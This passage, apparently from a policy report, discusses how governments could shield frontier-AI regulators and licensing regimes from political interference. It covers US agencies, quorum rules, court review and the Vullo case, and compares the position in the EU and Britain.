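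In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said three senior officials would report to White House advisers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes critics' fear that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

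One safeguard against abuse is to write the conditions for a licence into the law and say that a developer who meets them *must* receive one. The developer then has a legal entitlement, so the government cannot refuse the licence without fair notice and a chance to respond. If the law says only that officials *may* grant a licence, the developer has a much weaker claim in court. Mark and Scher advise Congress to state clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

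The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit a president's control over a commission by requiring a minimum number of members to be present for any decision, or by requiring more than a bare majority to agree. If the president's party held three of five seats, a four-vote rule would require support from the other party. But Trump removed both of the FTC's Democratic members in 2025, and a president who did the same to an AI commission under such rules could leave it unable to act. That would keep every new model off the market if models needed prior approval, or let every model through if they could go on sale unless the commission objected.

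Quick access to a judge is a better protection, especially if the government has to justify its order. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power includes both and expires unless officials renew it. A duty to publish test results by a fixed date would also make it harder to hide an unwelcome finding. Confidential details could go to a congressional committee instead.

But courts can't prevent every threat a regulator might make. In 2018 New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that such pressure would violate the First Amendment, but in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages. Her former department will house the office that administers New York's AI safety law. A frontier developer with several licences to renew might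 give in to a private threat long before a judge heard the case.

### What differs in Europe and Britain

*Loper Bright*, *Slaughter* and the First Amendment do not apply in the EU or Britain. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but lets governments restrict it where necessary and proportionate, and expressly permits them to license broadcasters. The British Parliament can give a regulator broad powers and protect its leaders from dismissal. The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission power to restrict models.

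Regulators in the EU and Britain also face political pressure. The European Commission enforces the AI Act while also negotiating trade with the United States, whose government has objected to European rules on American technology companies. In January 2025 British ministers pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority because they wanted more emphasis on economic growth, and temporarily replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business. Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to block a model, even if it finds weaknesses.
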